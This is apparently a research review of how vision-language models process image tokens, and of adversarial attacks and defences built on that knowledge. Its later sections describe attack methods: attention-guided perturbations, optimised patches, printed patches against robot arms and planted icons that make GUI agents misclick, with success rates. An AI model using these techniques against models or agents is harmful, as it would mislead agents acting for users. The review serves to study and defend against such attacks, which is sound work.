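A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as an object's position, from a model's internal vectors. If it works on new images, the vectors contain that information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe might find "overdue" in the stamp's tokens even when the user has asked only for the supplier's name.

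Researchers can also read image tokens through the model's output vocabulary, a method known as the logit lens. To choose a word, a language model multiplies its final vector h by a matrix W that gives every word in the vocabulary a score:

probabilities = softmax(W h)

The logit lens applies the model's word-prediction step to an image token's vector partway through the network and lists the most probable words. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tried it on LLaVA 1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. In the later layers, the words often described the matching part of the picture, including details such as the diamond pattern on a sweater. Even in the best layer for each image, however, an average of only 23.7% of an object's tokens produced its name.

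A readable word may also have no effect on the answer. In a picture of apples, some background tokens produced numbers that may have been a count of the apples. When Neo and colleagues removed those tokens, the model's description stayed the same.

The opposite error is to conclude that information is absent because the lens produces nonsense. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) combined the weights of the heads that models use to transcribe text and applied them to image tokens before the vocabulary step. This lens produced sensible words from the first layer of the language model, where the ordinary one produced mostly noise, so the information was already there in a form the ordinary lens couldn't decode.

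They also reversed the method to edit the tokens. After they replaced the vector for "ant" with the one for "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod resting on a plant stem. This is much stronger evidence than a readable word, because the edit changed what the model wrote. However, the lens was still not a good guide to an object's position. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap between an object and the tokens the lens matched to its name was only 0.19 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.25 for the 2B model.

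### Removing an object's tokens

Ablation tests dependence more directly. A researcher removes a token or switches off a component and checks whether the answer changes. Neo and colleagues used images in which one object filled about 2% to 4% of the area. To exclude guesses based on the surroundings, they kept only images in which the model identified the object when it was visible but failed when noise covered it. They then ran the intact image through the encoder and replaced selected image tokens with an average token.

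The table shows the percentage of LLaVA 1.5's correct identifications that became wrong. The model had to describe the picture freely, say whether the object was present, or answer a specific question such as what was on the bed.

| Image tokens replaced | Average number | Free description | Yes or no | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
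| Tokens ranked highest by a gradient method | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tokens with unusually large vectors | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The widely repeated finding that removing an object's tokens cuts identification accuracy by over 70% applies to free description, with the adjacent tokens also removed. In total, about 33 of the picture's 576 image tokens were removed. Removing random tokens had almost no effect, so the information was concentrated around the object. Removing the tokens with unusually large vectors also had little effect, which fits the evidence that such tokens summarise the scene and are less useful for details.

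The object's own tokens held less of the information than the headline figure suggests. The researchers selected only images on which covering the object made the model fail. Removing the object's tokens after the encoder made it fail on only a third of these images in free description. Much of the information had presumably spread to neighbouring tokens, so the tokens that held it did not exactly match the region the answer depended on.

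The LLaVA results may also come from a small sample. The filtered collection contained 4,318 images, but the percentages for free description and yes-or-no questions match whole numbers out of about 40. If the sample was that small, the true value behind the 71.8% could plausibly lie between 56% and 83%. The main conclusion does not depend on this sample, because removing the same kinds of tokens from a second model, LLaVA-Phi, produced a figure of 82.9%, and a larger study in 2026 found a similar pattern.

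### Naming an object and locating it

That larger study, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026), covered 2,248 objects. Three models were asked to name the objects in a photograph and, separately, to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. The table shows accuracy before and after the researchers replaced the object's own tokens.

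| Model | Box, intact | Box, tokens replaced | Name, intact | Name, tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 35.3% | 5.9% | 58.1% | 19.4% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 47.0% | 7.4% | 65.3% | 31.4% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 72.6% | 11.3% | 83.3% | 33.2% |

Replacing 8% of the tokens at random lowered performance by less than two percentage points on either task. Both tasks therefore depended on the object's tokens, and replacing those tokens lowered performance more on drawing the box.

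Schaumlöffel and colleagues also trained linear probes at every layer to predict each image token's row and column. Position was easy to read in the encoder's early layers, but it had largely faded by the last ones and was still hard to read when the tokens entered the language model. It then became readable again, peaking at layer 12 or 13 in the LLaVA models and layer 7 in InternVL. The researchers think the language model rebuilds the grid from the order of the tokens and from remaining traces that mark the picture's corners. Someone who probed only the encoder's output might wrongly conclude that the model had lost this position information.

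To test whether the models use this order, the researchers randomly shuffled all the image tokens. LLaVA 7B's box accuracy fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, while its naming accuracy rose slightly. The model needed the token order to locate an object but not to name it.

The researchers conclude that the tokens mark an object's extent and that their arrangement inside it matters little. When they copied object tokens into the surrounding area, the predicted boxes grew to match. Shuffling the tokens within an object hardly affected the LLaVA models, but it cut box accuracy from 72.6% to 37.7% in InternVL, a more modern model, so the conclusion fits LLaVA much better than InternVL.

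#### Which heads do the work

To find the components involved, Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared a run on the original photograph with a run on a copy with the object erased. They then copied one head's activity from the original run into the second run and measured how much the model's error fell. If erasing the object raised the error from 2 to 10, for example, and restoring one head lowered it to 6, that head would account for half the difference.

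Only a few heads had a large effect, and they differed by task. Of the ten most important heads for naming objects, two were also among the ten most important for locating them in LLaVA, and one in InternVL. But switching off the naming heads also made the models much worse at locating objects, which suggests that the models identify an object first and then work out its extent. A list of "location heads" would therefore omit some of the heads needed to locate an object.

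### Heads that move image information to text

Kim and colleagues studied how information moves from image tokens to the text tokens that produce an answer. They asked ten models to name the main object in a picture. Switching off attention heads one at a time revealed little. In 80% of cases in LLaVA 1.5 7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect, probably because other heads made up for the missing one.

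They therefore switched off many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

predicted score = b + Σₕ θₕ xₕ

Here xₕ is 1 if head h is on and 0 if it is off, and θₕ estimates that head's contribution. On average, this sum explained more than 77% of the variation in the score for every model. The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. A head's attention to the image did not predict its importance, and some early LLaVA heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little.

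The information went straight to the last few tokens before the answer, which mark the start of the assistant's turn. The words of the question received hardly any of it. Only some of the object's image tokens contributed, along with a few from the background.

A head can be enough to restore part of an answer without being necessary for it, so the small number of important heads in Schaumlöffel and colleagues' study, which used a different test, doesn't necessarily conflict with this picture of shared work. Kim and colleagues needed far fewer heads to reproduce most of a model's performance than they had to switch off to destroy it, and the gap widened in larger models. Disabling the heads that normally carry some information therefore may not stop that information from flowing.

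How much a head attends to the image may be less informative than whether its attention shifts with the question. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and looked for heads whose attention moved to whichever panel the question was about. They picked 100 of the model's 1,152 heads and forced them to attend to a chosen panel. The model then described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Redirecting random heads did not work, and redirecting every head produced gibberish. Heads chosen for how much or how narrowly they attended to the image also steered the answer, but less reliably.

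Even a set of heads that can steer the answer may perform only one step of the process. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found that the published gaze heads read the current item. They hardly overlap with the heads that select which item to read or those that pass information on.

#### Heads for text are not only for text

Feucht and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly they promoted the printed word, and switching off the top 10% destroyed the models' ability to transcribe words. But the name "text heads" describes how researchers found these heads better than it describes what they do. When the researchers directed Qwen3-VL-8B's heads at a bird's wing, the model output "feathers". *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) also found that text-reading heads overlap with heads that retrieve and copy information in general.

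The attention heads that a model uses to read a word in an image are not necessarily the ones through which the word misleads it. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) distinguishes the two in its review of research on text in images, including work on the heads in CLIP that transmit misleading text.

### What ablation can miss

Ablation can show that a model can work without a component, but the model may still use it whenever it is available. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* with two routes from image to answer. On the direct route, the last token before the answer takes information from the image tokens. On the other, the information first passes into the question tokens.

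Qwen3-VL-4B normally uses the direct route and falls back on the other only when the direct one is blocked. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route, the model's accuracy at naming objects in photographs did not fall. They also ran the model on one picture with the direct route open, but replaced the vectors of the question's tokens with those from a run on a different picture. In 97% of cases, the answer matched the picture whose image tokens were still in place.

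The normal route also depended on the task. When the question was about the relative positions of two objects, the answer followed the replaced question tokens in 91% of cases. Listing possible answers in the prompt also shifted object naming towards the route through the question. These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed about the route. They also mean that a component found with one prompt may matter less with another, and an agent's prompts vary constantly.

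### From photographs to screens

Most of these experiments used open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer and asked about one object in a photograph, but some findings extend to larger models. Gandikota and Bau found gaze heads in models with up to 32 billion parameters, though not in every model family, and Salazar and colleagues confirmed their main results on Qwen3-VL-32B. The largest model in Feucht and colleagues' study has 34 billion parameters. These methods need white-box access, so outside researchers can't apply them to the leading closed models.

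Image tokens often lose their connection to their original region as the language model processes them, according to *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026). A heat map made from the later layers could therefore point to the wrong part of a screen. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) also classed about 40% of image tokens as sinks or "dead" tokens.

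Text may be harder to locate than objects. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) compared models' internal vectors for images with and without their text, then removed the main differences at each layer to see where this damaged reading most. In Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers, the most sensitive layer was 18 for text in everyday scenes, 30 for a general reading benchmark and 4 for infographics. In InternVL3.5-4B, it was 2 for everyday scenes and 17 for infographics. They warn that the method is less reliable for dense documents. Many application windows look more like dense documents than like street signs.

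Most research on screens aims to make agents more accurate or efficient. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) uses the attention of selected heads to find buttons and other interface elements, so component localisation can be useful on screens. But its model was fine-tuned on 101,000 screenshots, and the same heads may be less useful in a model without that training. *When Text Matters* (2026) examines methods that save computation by dropping image tokens that appear unimportant. These methods sometimes discard the region containing the text the user asked about, which is a further reason to distrust importance scores on text-heavy images.

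*ScreenHaystack* (2026) placed simple, clearly visible targets at different positions on real interface backgrounds. Models located them much less accurately in certain regions, which the paper calls blind zones. This shows that the output depends on where a target is on the screen, but it doesn't identify which tokens or heads cause the failure. An instruction in a blind zone could still be harmful, because a model might read the words correctly even if it gives the wrong coordinates for them.

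## What attackers have gained from knowing where a model is sensitive

An attacker who can change only a small part of an image, or can change the whole image only slightly, should do better by targeting the parts the model relies on. Several studies have tested how much better, locating these parts using attention weights, changes in the model's answers or the layout of the screen. These methods are all forms of spatial localisation, and none of the attacks targeted particular attention heads.

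The main results mostly compare a new attack with older ones. A new attack usually differs from earlier ones in several ways, so its advantage may have little to do with knowing where the model is sensitive. Comparing the same attack on regions chosen for their sensitivity and on random regions is more informative.

### An attention map borrowed from an open model

SAGA is an attack that tries to make a model describe a picture as something else, such as two giraffes in a zoo. The attacker can change every pixel, but only slightly, so changes to unimportant parts are wasted. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) used an attention map from one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, taken while it captioned the original picture, to choose which regions to alter and in what order. They then tested the altered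 pictures on ten other models, without using those models' weights or attention.

The strongest earlier methods altered regions chosen at random. The table gives the share of 1,000 pictures on which the attack succeeded. An attack counted as successful if a separate language model rated the caption as similar enough to the attacker's text, which roughly means that both described the same subject.

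| Model | Best earlier method | SAGA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
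| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

SAGA did better on every model, by 7 percentage points on average, but the attention map accounts for only part of this. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kwak and colleagues changed how the regions were chosen and kept the rest of the attack the same. The attack succeeded 51.8% of the time with high-attention regions, 47.2% with random ones and 46.2% with low-attention ones. Choosing high-attention regions instead of random ones therefore accounted for about 5 points of the 16-point gain on Gemini, and most of the rest presumably came from working through the regions in stages. On Qwen3-VL-235B, high-attention regions beat random ones by 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance in a test of this size.

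This comparison may understate how much a map helps an attacker who controls only a small region. SAGA gradually widens the area it alters, so the three versions probably ended up changing many of the same parts of the image. Kwak and colleagues also tried a version that kept altering a single high-attention region. It succeeded 31% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 36% for an earlier method that used no map. Knowing the most sensitive place was not enough by itself. But they did not test a single random region, so the result doesn't show whether the map helped when only one region could be altered.

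The choice of model used to produce the map made little difference. Against LLaVA 1.5 7B, maps from LLaVA models gave success rates of 69% and 71%, and the map from Qwen gave 67%. Against the large Qwen model, the Qwen map gave 65% and the LLaVA maps 61% and 63%. An attacker who can't inspect a closed model therefore seems to lose only a few percentage points by using a map from an open one. The researchers conclude that attention identifies weaknesses that many models share. The evidence for that is fairly weak, because low-attention regions worked nearly as well as high-attention ones on Gemini.

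SAGA also altered the pictures less visibly than the other attacks, by all six of the study's distortion measures. This could matter to an attacker whose picture has to get past a human moderator. But the gain in success rate largely disappeared when the researchers applied a published defence to the pictures. Across four models, SAGA's average success rate fell to 24%, compared with 22% for the best earlier method.

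None of these tests involved an agent. The attacker controlled the whole picture, the model only had to describe it, and an attack succeeded if the caption was wrong. Newer models have replaced those in the table, so the success rates are a poor guide to current products. The comparisons between versions of the attack will probably stay useful for longer, although SAGA's advantage varied eightfold among these ten models.

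### Finding sensitive regions from the answers alone

An attacker can find sensitive regions without an attention map. In November, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) published HardPatch, an attack that uses only the model's answers, in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*. They covered one part of a picture at a time and checked how much the meaning of the answer changed. This is a form of ablation, so it shows more directly than attention weights do which parts of the picture the output depends on.

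HardPatch then puts optimised patches on the most sensitive parts of the picture to try to make the model give a short answer such as "Unknown". The patches cover at most four of 49 equal regions, or about 8% of the area. Ai and colleagues scored each answer by its similarity to the attacker's phrase. On BLIP-2, an older open model, the score for classifying pictures was 0.862 with regions ranked by sensitivity and 0.714 with regions in random order.

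These are similarity scores, not success rates, and their scale does not start at zero. Averaged over four open models and three tasks, the results were:

| Condition | Similarity to the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0.45 |
| One patch, most sensitive region | 0.66 |
| Up to four patches, random regions | 0.70 |
| Up to four patches, most sensitive regions | 0.85 |

Placing patches on random regions produced almost two thirds of the total rise, and using the ranking to choose regions produced the rest. The ranking contributed more than it did in SAGA, perhaps because placement matters more when patches cover so little of the picture. The amount of space also mattered, since a single patch on the most sensitive region scored lower than up to four patches on random regions for every model and task.

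The optimised pattern was also essential. When Ai and colleagues covered the sensitive regions without adding a pattern, the similarity stayed close to its level for unaltered pictures, so the attack did not work just by hiding the important part of the scene.

These scores are hard to convert into a risk. An average of 0.85 could mean that most answers came fairly close to the phrase, or that many matched it exactly while others were far off. The four models in the comparison are several years old. HardPatch also scored 0.76 on GPT-4V and 0.77 on Claude 3.5, but the researchers did not report a random-order comparison for either, so these results don't show how much the ranking helped on closed models.

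HardPatch is also limited in practice because the sensitive regions differed between pictures and between models. A universal version, with the same patches on every picture, did worse, so the attacker has to query the target model about each particular picture, typically 100 to 300 times. Someone who uploads a picture to a chatbot can do this, but someone who plants a picture on a web page can't map the sensitive regions in advance without knowing the user's screen and request.

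### Choosing where to put a patch in a robot's view

Robots are a natural setting for research on placement because an attacker may be able to choose where in a room to put an object. Some robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a typed instruction directly into movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used an attention map from such a model to choose where to place a patch. The map came from the model under attack, so the attacker needed partial access to that model. The attacker saw only the opening part of the robot's task and had to leave the same patch in place for the rest.

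In simulation, the robot failed 81% of its tasks on average under this attack, compared with 59% under the best of three earlier patch attacks given the same opening frames. The new attack also optimised the patch for a different goal, so the 22-point gap does not measure the effect of placement alone. Wang and colleagues compared attention-based placement with random placement on only one of the four groups of tasks. They report that attention-based placement consistently did better, but do not state an average gain in the text. They leave comparisons with stronger ways of choosing a location to future work.

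A related test suggests that the details of the map matter somewhat. Choosing the location from the latest frame the attacker had seen gave the 81% figure, while averaging attention over all the earlier frames gave 78%. The two methods performed almost equally when the attacker had seen only a very short opening.

The study counts every failed task as a success for the attacker, but the robot sometimes fails without an attack. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested the same model, OpenVLA, on the same four groups of tasks. Without any attack, it failed 25% of the tasks on average.

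Wang and colleagues also printed a patch and tested it on a real robot arm. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per task in each condition. These drops are far too large to be chance, and they show that the attack can work when printed and seen through a real camera. But the researchers did not try the printed patch in other places, so the test doesn't show how much the choice of location contributed. They also did not try an unoptimised printed patch in the same place, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from an unfamiliar object being in view.

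### Misleading icons near the right button

The study closest to a working computer agent is *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). It added ordinary, harmless-looking icons to screenshots to make agents click in the wrong place, without using any information from inside a model. A language model received the screenshot, the user's instruction and the position of the correct button, and suggested which icons to add and where. The agent's clicks then guided further suggestions.

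The researchers tested 19 models on 885 screenshots, excluding for each model those it got wrong without an attack. On the most robust models, the attack succeeded 3.5 to 6.9 times as often as random placement. The highest ratio was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which missed the correct button in 22.2% of cases under the attack and about 3.2% under random placement. The ratio is approximate because the study counted attempts differently for the two attacks.

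The random version used random icons as well as random positions, and it did not use the agent's clicks, so these figures do not isolate the value of knowing where to put an icon. Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which the language model chose the icons but their positions were random. The table shows how often, in per cent, two agents missed the correct button. The ranges cover icons optimised against each of the two models.

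| Icons and positions | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GUI-Owl-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random icons, random positions | 7.6 | 23.4 |
| Chosen icons, random positions | 26.5–27.4 | 42.0–45.3 |
| Chosen icons, chosen positions | 33.0–34.4 | 51.0–51.7 |

Choosing the positions added 5.6 to 9.0 percentage points, a fifth to a third of the total gain. Most of the gain came from choosing icons that the agent might confuse with the right one, helped by feedback from the agent's clicks.

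Position mattered more when the attacker wanted the agent to click the added icon than when the goal was only to make it miss the button. On UI-TARS, chosen positions raised the rate of clicks on the icon from 13.6–16.3% to 22.5–23.7%. These clicks are more useful to an attacker because a planted icon could in principle open a link, while a stray click may do nothing. The icons in the study had no function, so the experiment measured only where the agent clicked.

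Icons optimised against UI-TARS worked about as well as icons optimised against GUI-Owl on every model the researchers tried. This suggests that the attack exploits conventions of screen design, such as placing similar icons side by side, more than the quirks of any one model. If so, studying a particular model's internals would do little to improve this kind of attack.

The attack succeeded more often when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the usual language model in suggesting icons. Its success rate rose from 22.2% to 26.9% against Claude itself and from 33.0% to 42.4% against UI-TARS. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model has some insight into its own blind spots. A simpler explanation is that Claude is better at suggesting confusing icons for any agent, since its suggestions improved the attack on UI-TARS even more than the attack on Claude.

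The attacker in this study had unrealistic advantages. They knew the user's instruction and the correct button, and could put icons almost anywhere on the screen as long as the icons did not cover the target. An attack also counted as successful if any of up to 15 attempts worked. In the first round of three attempts, the success rate against Claude was 7.0%.

### When the pattern matters more than the place

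A map of sensitive regions describes the image before the attack, but a patch can change which regions matter. Xu and colleagues showed this with an attack called EDPA, whose patches disrupt the output of a robot's vision encoder. They put a patch in the top-left corner of OpenVLA's camera image and examined the attention from the instruction's words to each part of the image. The patch shifted most of this attention from the robot arm and the relevant objects to the corner, in both the first and the last layer. A patch of random noise had no such effect in the first layer.

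The robot's behaviour also suggests that the patch caused the failures, for which attention alone would be weak evidence. OpenVLA failed every simulated task with an EDPA patch in view, compared with 47% with a patch of random noise and 25% with no patch. Two other robot models failed less often under attack. OpenVLA-OFT failed 65% of its tasks under attack and 3% without it, while π0 failed 46% under attack and 15% without it. Both also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and each camera's image had its own patch in these tests.

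The attacker needed the weights of the vision encoder but not those of the whole model. Xu and colleagues did not compare different placements. A better one might have strengthened the attack on the two more robust models, but not on OpenVLA, where the attack was already as strong as it could be.

Both robot studies also tested an earlier attack, UADA, on OpenVLA. It made 97% of tasks fail in Xu and colleagues' experiments and 59% when Wang and colleagues limited it to the opening frames. The studies also differed in other ways, such as how long the attacker spent on each patch, so the gap has no single explanation. But it suggests that an attacker's data and computing effort can matter at least as much as the choice of location.

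In *InfraQR* (2026), Li, Han and colleagues went further and deliberately kept their patches away from the main object. They placed patterns at the edge of infrared images to attack the models that interpret them. The patterns look like QR codes but need not contain a readable message. On 300 images, the patterns reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP from 98.67% to 0.70%. The accuracy of three other CLIP-type encoders fell from at least 96% to 3.6%, 10.8% and 62.4%.

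This is only partial evidence against the value of location knowledge, because the attack does use some. For each image, Li and colleagues tried a plain grey square at several positions along the edge and picked the position that most weakened the encoder's match with the right answer. They did not report results for a random edge position. When they put three earlier kinds of pattern in the same places, CLIP's accuracy fell by 12 points at most, whereas their own pattern made it fail almost completely. Since the location was held constant, the difference came from the pattern.

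The effect was much weaker on complete VLMs, whose weights the attacker did not use. On a scale where a caption identical in meaning to the original scores 100, captions of the InfraQR images scored between 67 and 92.5. One of the earlier patterns did slightly more damage than InfraQR in two of the six tests. In a separate test, accuracy on questions about the images fell by 11 to 17 points, but the attacker knew the question and the correct answer when making the patch.

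The effect was probably weaker because a strong signal at the edge can outweigh the object more easily in CLIP's single summary vector than in a VLM's many image tokens. It may also have been weaker because the patterns were optimised on encoders, not on the VLMs that answered.

### Attackers who can't choose the place

A map of where a model is sensitive across the whole screen is of limited use to an attacker who controls only one picture on it. A person who posts a picture on a social network doesn't decide where it will appear on someone else's screen, and a merchant can change the picture of their own product but not the rest of the page. An advertiser may be able to pay for a more prominent slot, but the website still decides which slots exist.

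Attackers have succeeded without targeting the regions where a model is most sensitive. Dai and colleagues optimised images that hijacked agents in most tasks from a single advertising slot or product image, although access to each model's weights probably helped far more than a better slot would have. Position may matter even less for written instructions, since moving the malicious message made no consistent difference in VPI-Bench.

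An attacker limited to a fixed slot could still use a sensitivity map to decide which parts of their own picture to alter. SAGA does roughly this, and its choice of regions added 2 to 5 percentage points in the two tests that isolated it. However, those pictures filled the model's whole input. In a screenshot, an advertisement may fill a few hundred image tokens or fewer, and the most sensitive region may lie outside it.

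These attackers also have the more basic problem of keeping an optimised pattern in the position it was made for. If the pattern is as fragile as AgentHijack's, which failed whenever the researchers moved it, choosing a sensitive region will not keep it working after it moves.

Knowing where to place an attack is probably most useful to someone who can walk into a room and choose where to put a printed patch or sign. But a robot's camera moves and people rearrange objects, so even a well-chosen place may not stay in view. There is little published evidence on this case, because Wang and colleagues compared attention-based and random placement only in simulation, and Xu and colleagues did not compare placements.

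## What defenders have gained from knowing where text is processed

Some defenders target particular attention heads, which the attackers described above do not. They find the heads that carry information about written words through a model, then switch them off. Other defenders cover or edit the parts of a picture that contain suspicious text.

An agent has to read the screen to do its work, so a defence that makes the model ignore text could stop an attack but leave the agent useless. A fair test of these methods must also measure how well the model can still read.

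### Switching off the heads that carry words

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) developed Dyslexify, a defence that protects CLIP encoders from typographic attacks, which use misleading text. They first looked for where in the encoder the text takes effect. The encoders they studied have an extra class token that collects information from the image tokens layer by layer. CLIP compares this token's final vector with the captions, so a misleading word has to reach the class token to change the answer.

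The researchers wrote a wrong label on each picture in ImageNet-100, a collection with 100 categories, and trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word. Information about the object built up gradually. The word probe performed poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the encoder, and was more than 99% accurate by the last layer. Attention layers added information about the word, while the layers between them tended to remove some of it.

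To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues placed text across the bottom two rows of squares in 10,000 photographs and gave each head h a score:

T(h) = Σₓ (attention to the squares with text in image x) / (attention to all squares in image x)

Attention here is the weight the class token gives to each square. On a grid with 16 rows, a head that spread its attention evenly would give 12.5% of it to the two rows of text. Most heads gave the text no extra attention, but a few in the second half of the encoder gave it far more. The written word could be read from the class token only after the layers containing these heads.

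High attention alone is weak evidence that a head matters, so the researchers used the score only to decide which heads to test first. They went down the ranking, stopping each head from writing to the class token, and kept it off if this improved accuracy on the mislabelled pictures. The search ended when accuracy on ordinary pictures had dropped by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row brought no improvement. Across five encoder sizes, the search switched off between 8 and 29 heads, at most 10.1% of the total.

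Another experiment confirmed that these heads help cause the errors. Misleading text had less effect when the researchers shifted the heads' attention away from the image, and more effect when they shifted it towards the image.

#### The results on one encoder

Dyslexify switched off a reported 29 of 288 heads in the encoder ViT-L. Accuracy on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 pictures with misleading notes, rose from 54.4% to 71.0%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures fell from 79.76% to 79.52%. Since the encoder misclassifies about a fifth of the ordinary pictures, some of the remaining errors on RTA-100 probably have nothing to do with the notes.

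Hufe and colleagues compared this with Defense-Prefix, which leaves the image encoder alone and changes the labels instead. It trains one extra token that goes in front of each class name before CLIP compares the names with the picture. The token's position matters. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) reports 63.1% accuracy on real attacks with the token at the beginning and 55.7% with it at the end. On ViT-L, the two defences performed as follows:

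| Pictures | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (1,000 attacks) | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Disentangling (180 attacks) | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT (110 attacks) | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Food-101, ordinary | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Aircraft, ordinary | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

Dyslexify did better than Defense-Prefix on two of the three sets of attacks, including the largest, but far worse on the third, so neither is clearly the better defence on this evidence. Preparing either one for ViT-L took about six and a half hours on a single graphics processor, but Dyslexify was nearly four times faster to prepare for the smallest encoder.

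#### Skin lesions

The researchers also tested Dyslexify on WhyLesionCLIP, a medical model built on ViT-L that classifies photographs of skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, written labels in the photographs lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. With Dyslexify, it scored 81.4% on the photographs with written labels, recovering about 19 of the 22 points lost, and 84.4% on the originals. On HAM10k, another collection of lesion photographs, Dyslexify recovered only about 5 of the 16 points lost.

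Lesion classification is close to an ideal use for Dyslexify, because the answer comes from the class token, the hospital or developer can modify the encoder, and the task doesn't require reading text.

### The loss that ordinary tests miss

A model can classify food and aircraft without reading anything, so the small losses on those pictures are weak evidence of how the defence affects reading. Hufe and colleagues measured reading separately by having the encoders match pictures of words to lists of candidates. ViT-L's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.5% with a short list and from 35.8% to 15.3% with a longer one. Across the five encoders, the loss ranged from 9 to 31 points. The researchers say their modified models do not suit applications that benefit from reading text, and a computer-use agent is such an application.

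A much simpler defence also protected the encoders better. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues ran a text-recognition program on each picture and blurred whatever text it found. On ImageNet-100 pictures with digitally added labels, this gave:

| Encoder | Ordinary picture | With misleading label | Dyslexify | Text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
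| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

On ViT-G, blurring recovered 90% of the lost accuracy and Dyslexify recovered 60%. Blurring needs no knowledge of the model's internals, but a text-recognition program has to run on every new picture. Dyslexify adds no work once the model's reading heads are switched off. The labels were in standard typefaces, which such programs find easily, and they might miss handwriting more often. Blurring all the text on a screen would disable an agent at least as much as switching off its reading heads.

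Dyslexify is also limited for agents because it protects only the class token. Many VLMs, including LLaVA, pass the image tokens to the language model. Dyslexify leaves those tokens unchanged, so the misleading word can still reach the language model through them.

The researchers also did not test Dyslexify against adaptive attacks. They argue that this is not feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written words against the defence. But attackers can also improve an attack by trial and error, as researchers did in the study of misleading icons using only the agent's clicks. The accuracy figures therefore apply to attackers who do not try to get around the defence.

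### A faster search, tested on complete VLMs

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, which appeared at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2026, improves on how Dyslexify ranks heads. A head can attend strongly to a token and take almost nothing from it, so the new score also considers the content. The method picks a random direction in the head's vector space and calculates how much each image token j contributes to the output in that direction:

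contribution of token j = Aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

Aⱼ is the attention weight on the token, Vⱼ is the strength of its content in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average strength over all tokens. With a weight of 0.2, a strength of 5 and an average of 2, the contribution is 0.2 × (5 − 2) = 0.6. A token with the same weight but average strength contributes nothing.

The method repeats this for many random directions and compares the average positive contribution of squares with text to that of the other squares. If the averages are 0.09 and 0.01, the head's score is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. Heads whose scores stand out from the rest of their layer count as text heads. The search needs 1,280 unlabelled pictures with added text and takes under a minute for each of the five CLIP encoders.

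The table below shows average accuracy across those encoders. The Dyslexify column gives results when that method was limited to the same small sample of pictures for ranking heads.

| Pictures | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify | Concept localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 63.6% | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| Disentangling | 67.8% | 67.6% | 78.7% |
| PAINT | 67.8% | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet-100 with realistic signs and labels | 70.1% | 72.8% | 77.0% |
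| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 81.4% | 81.3% | 81.0% |

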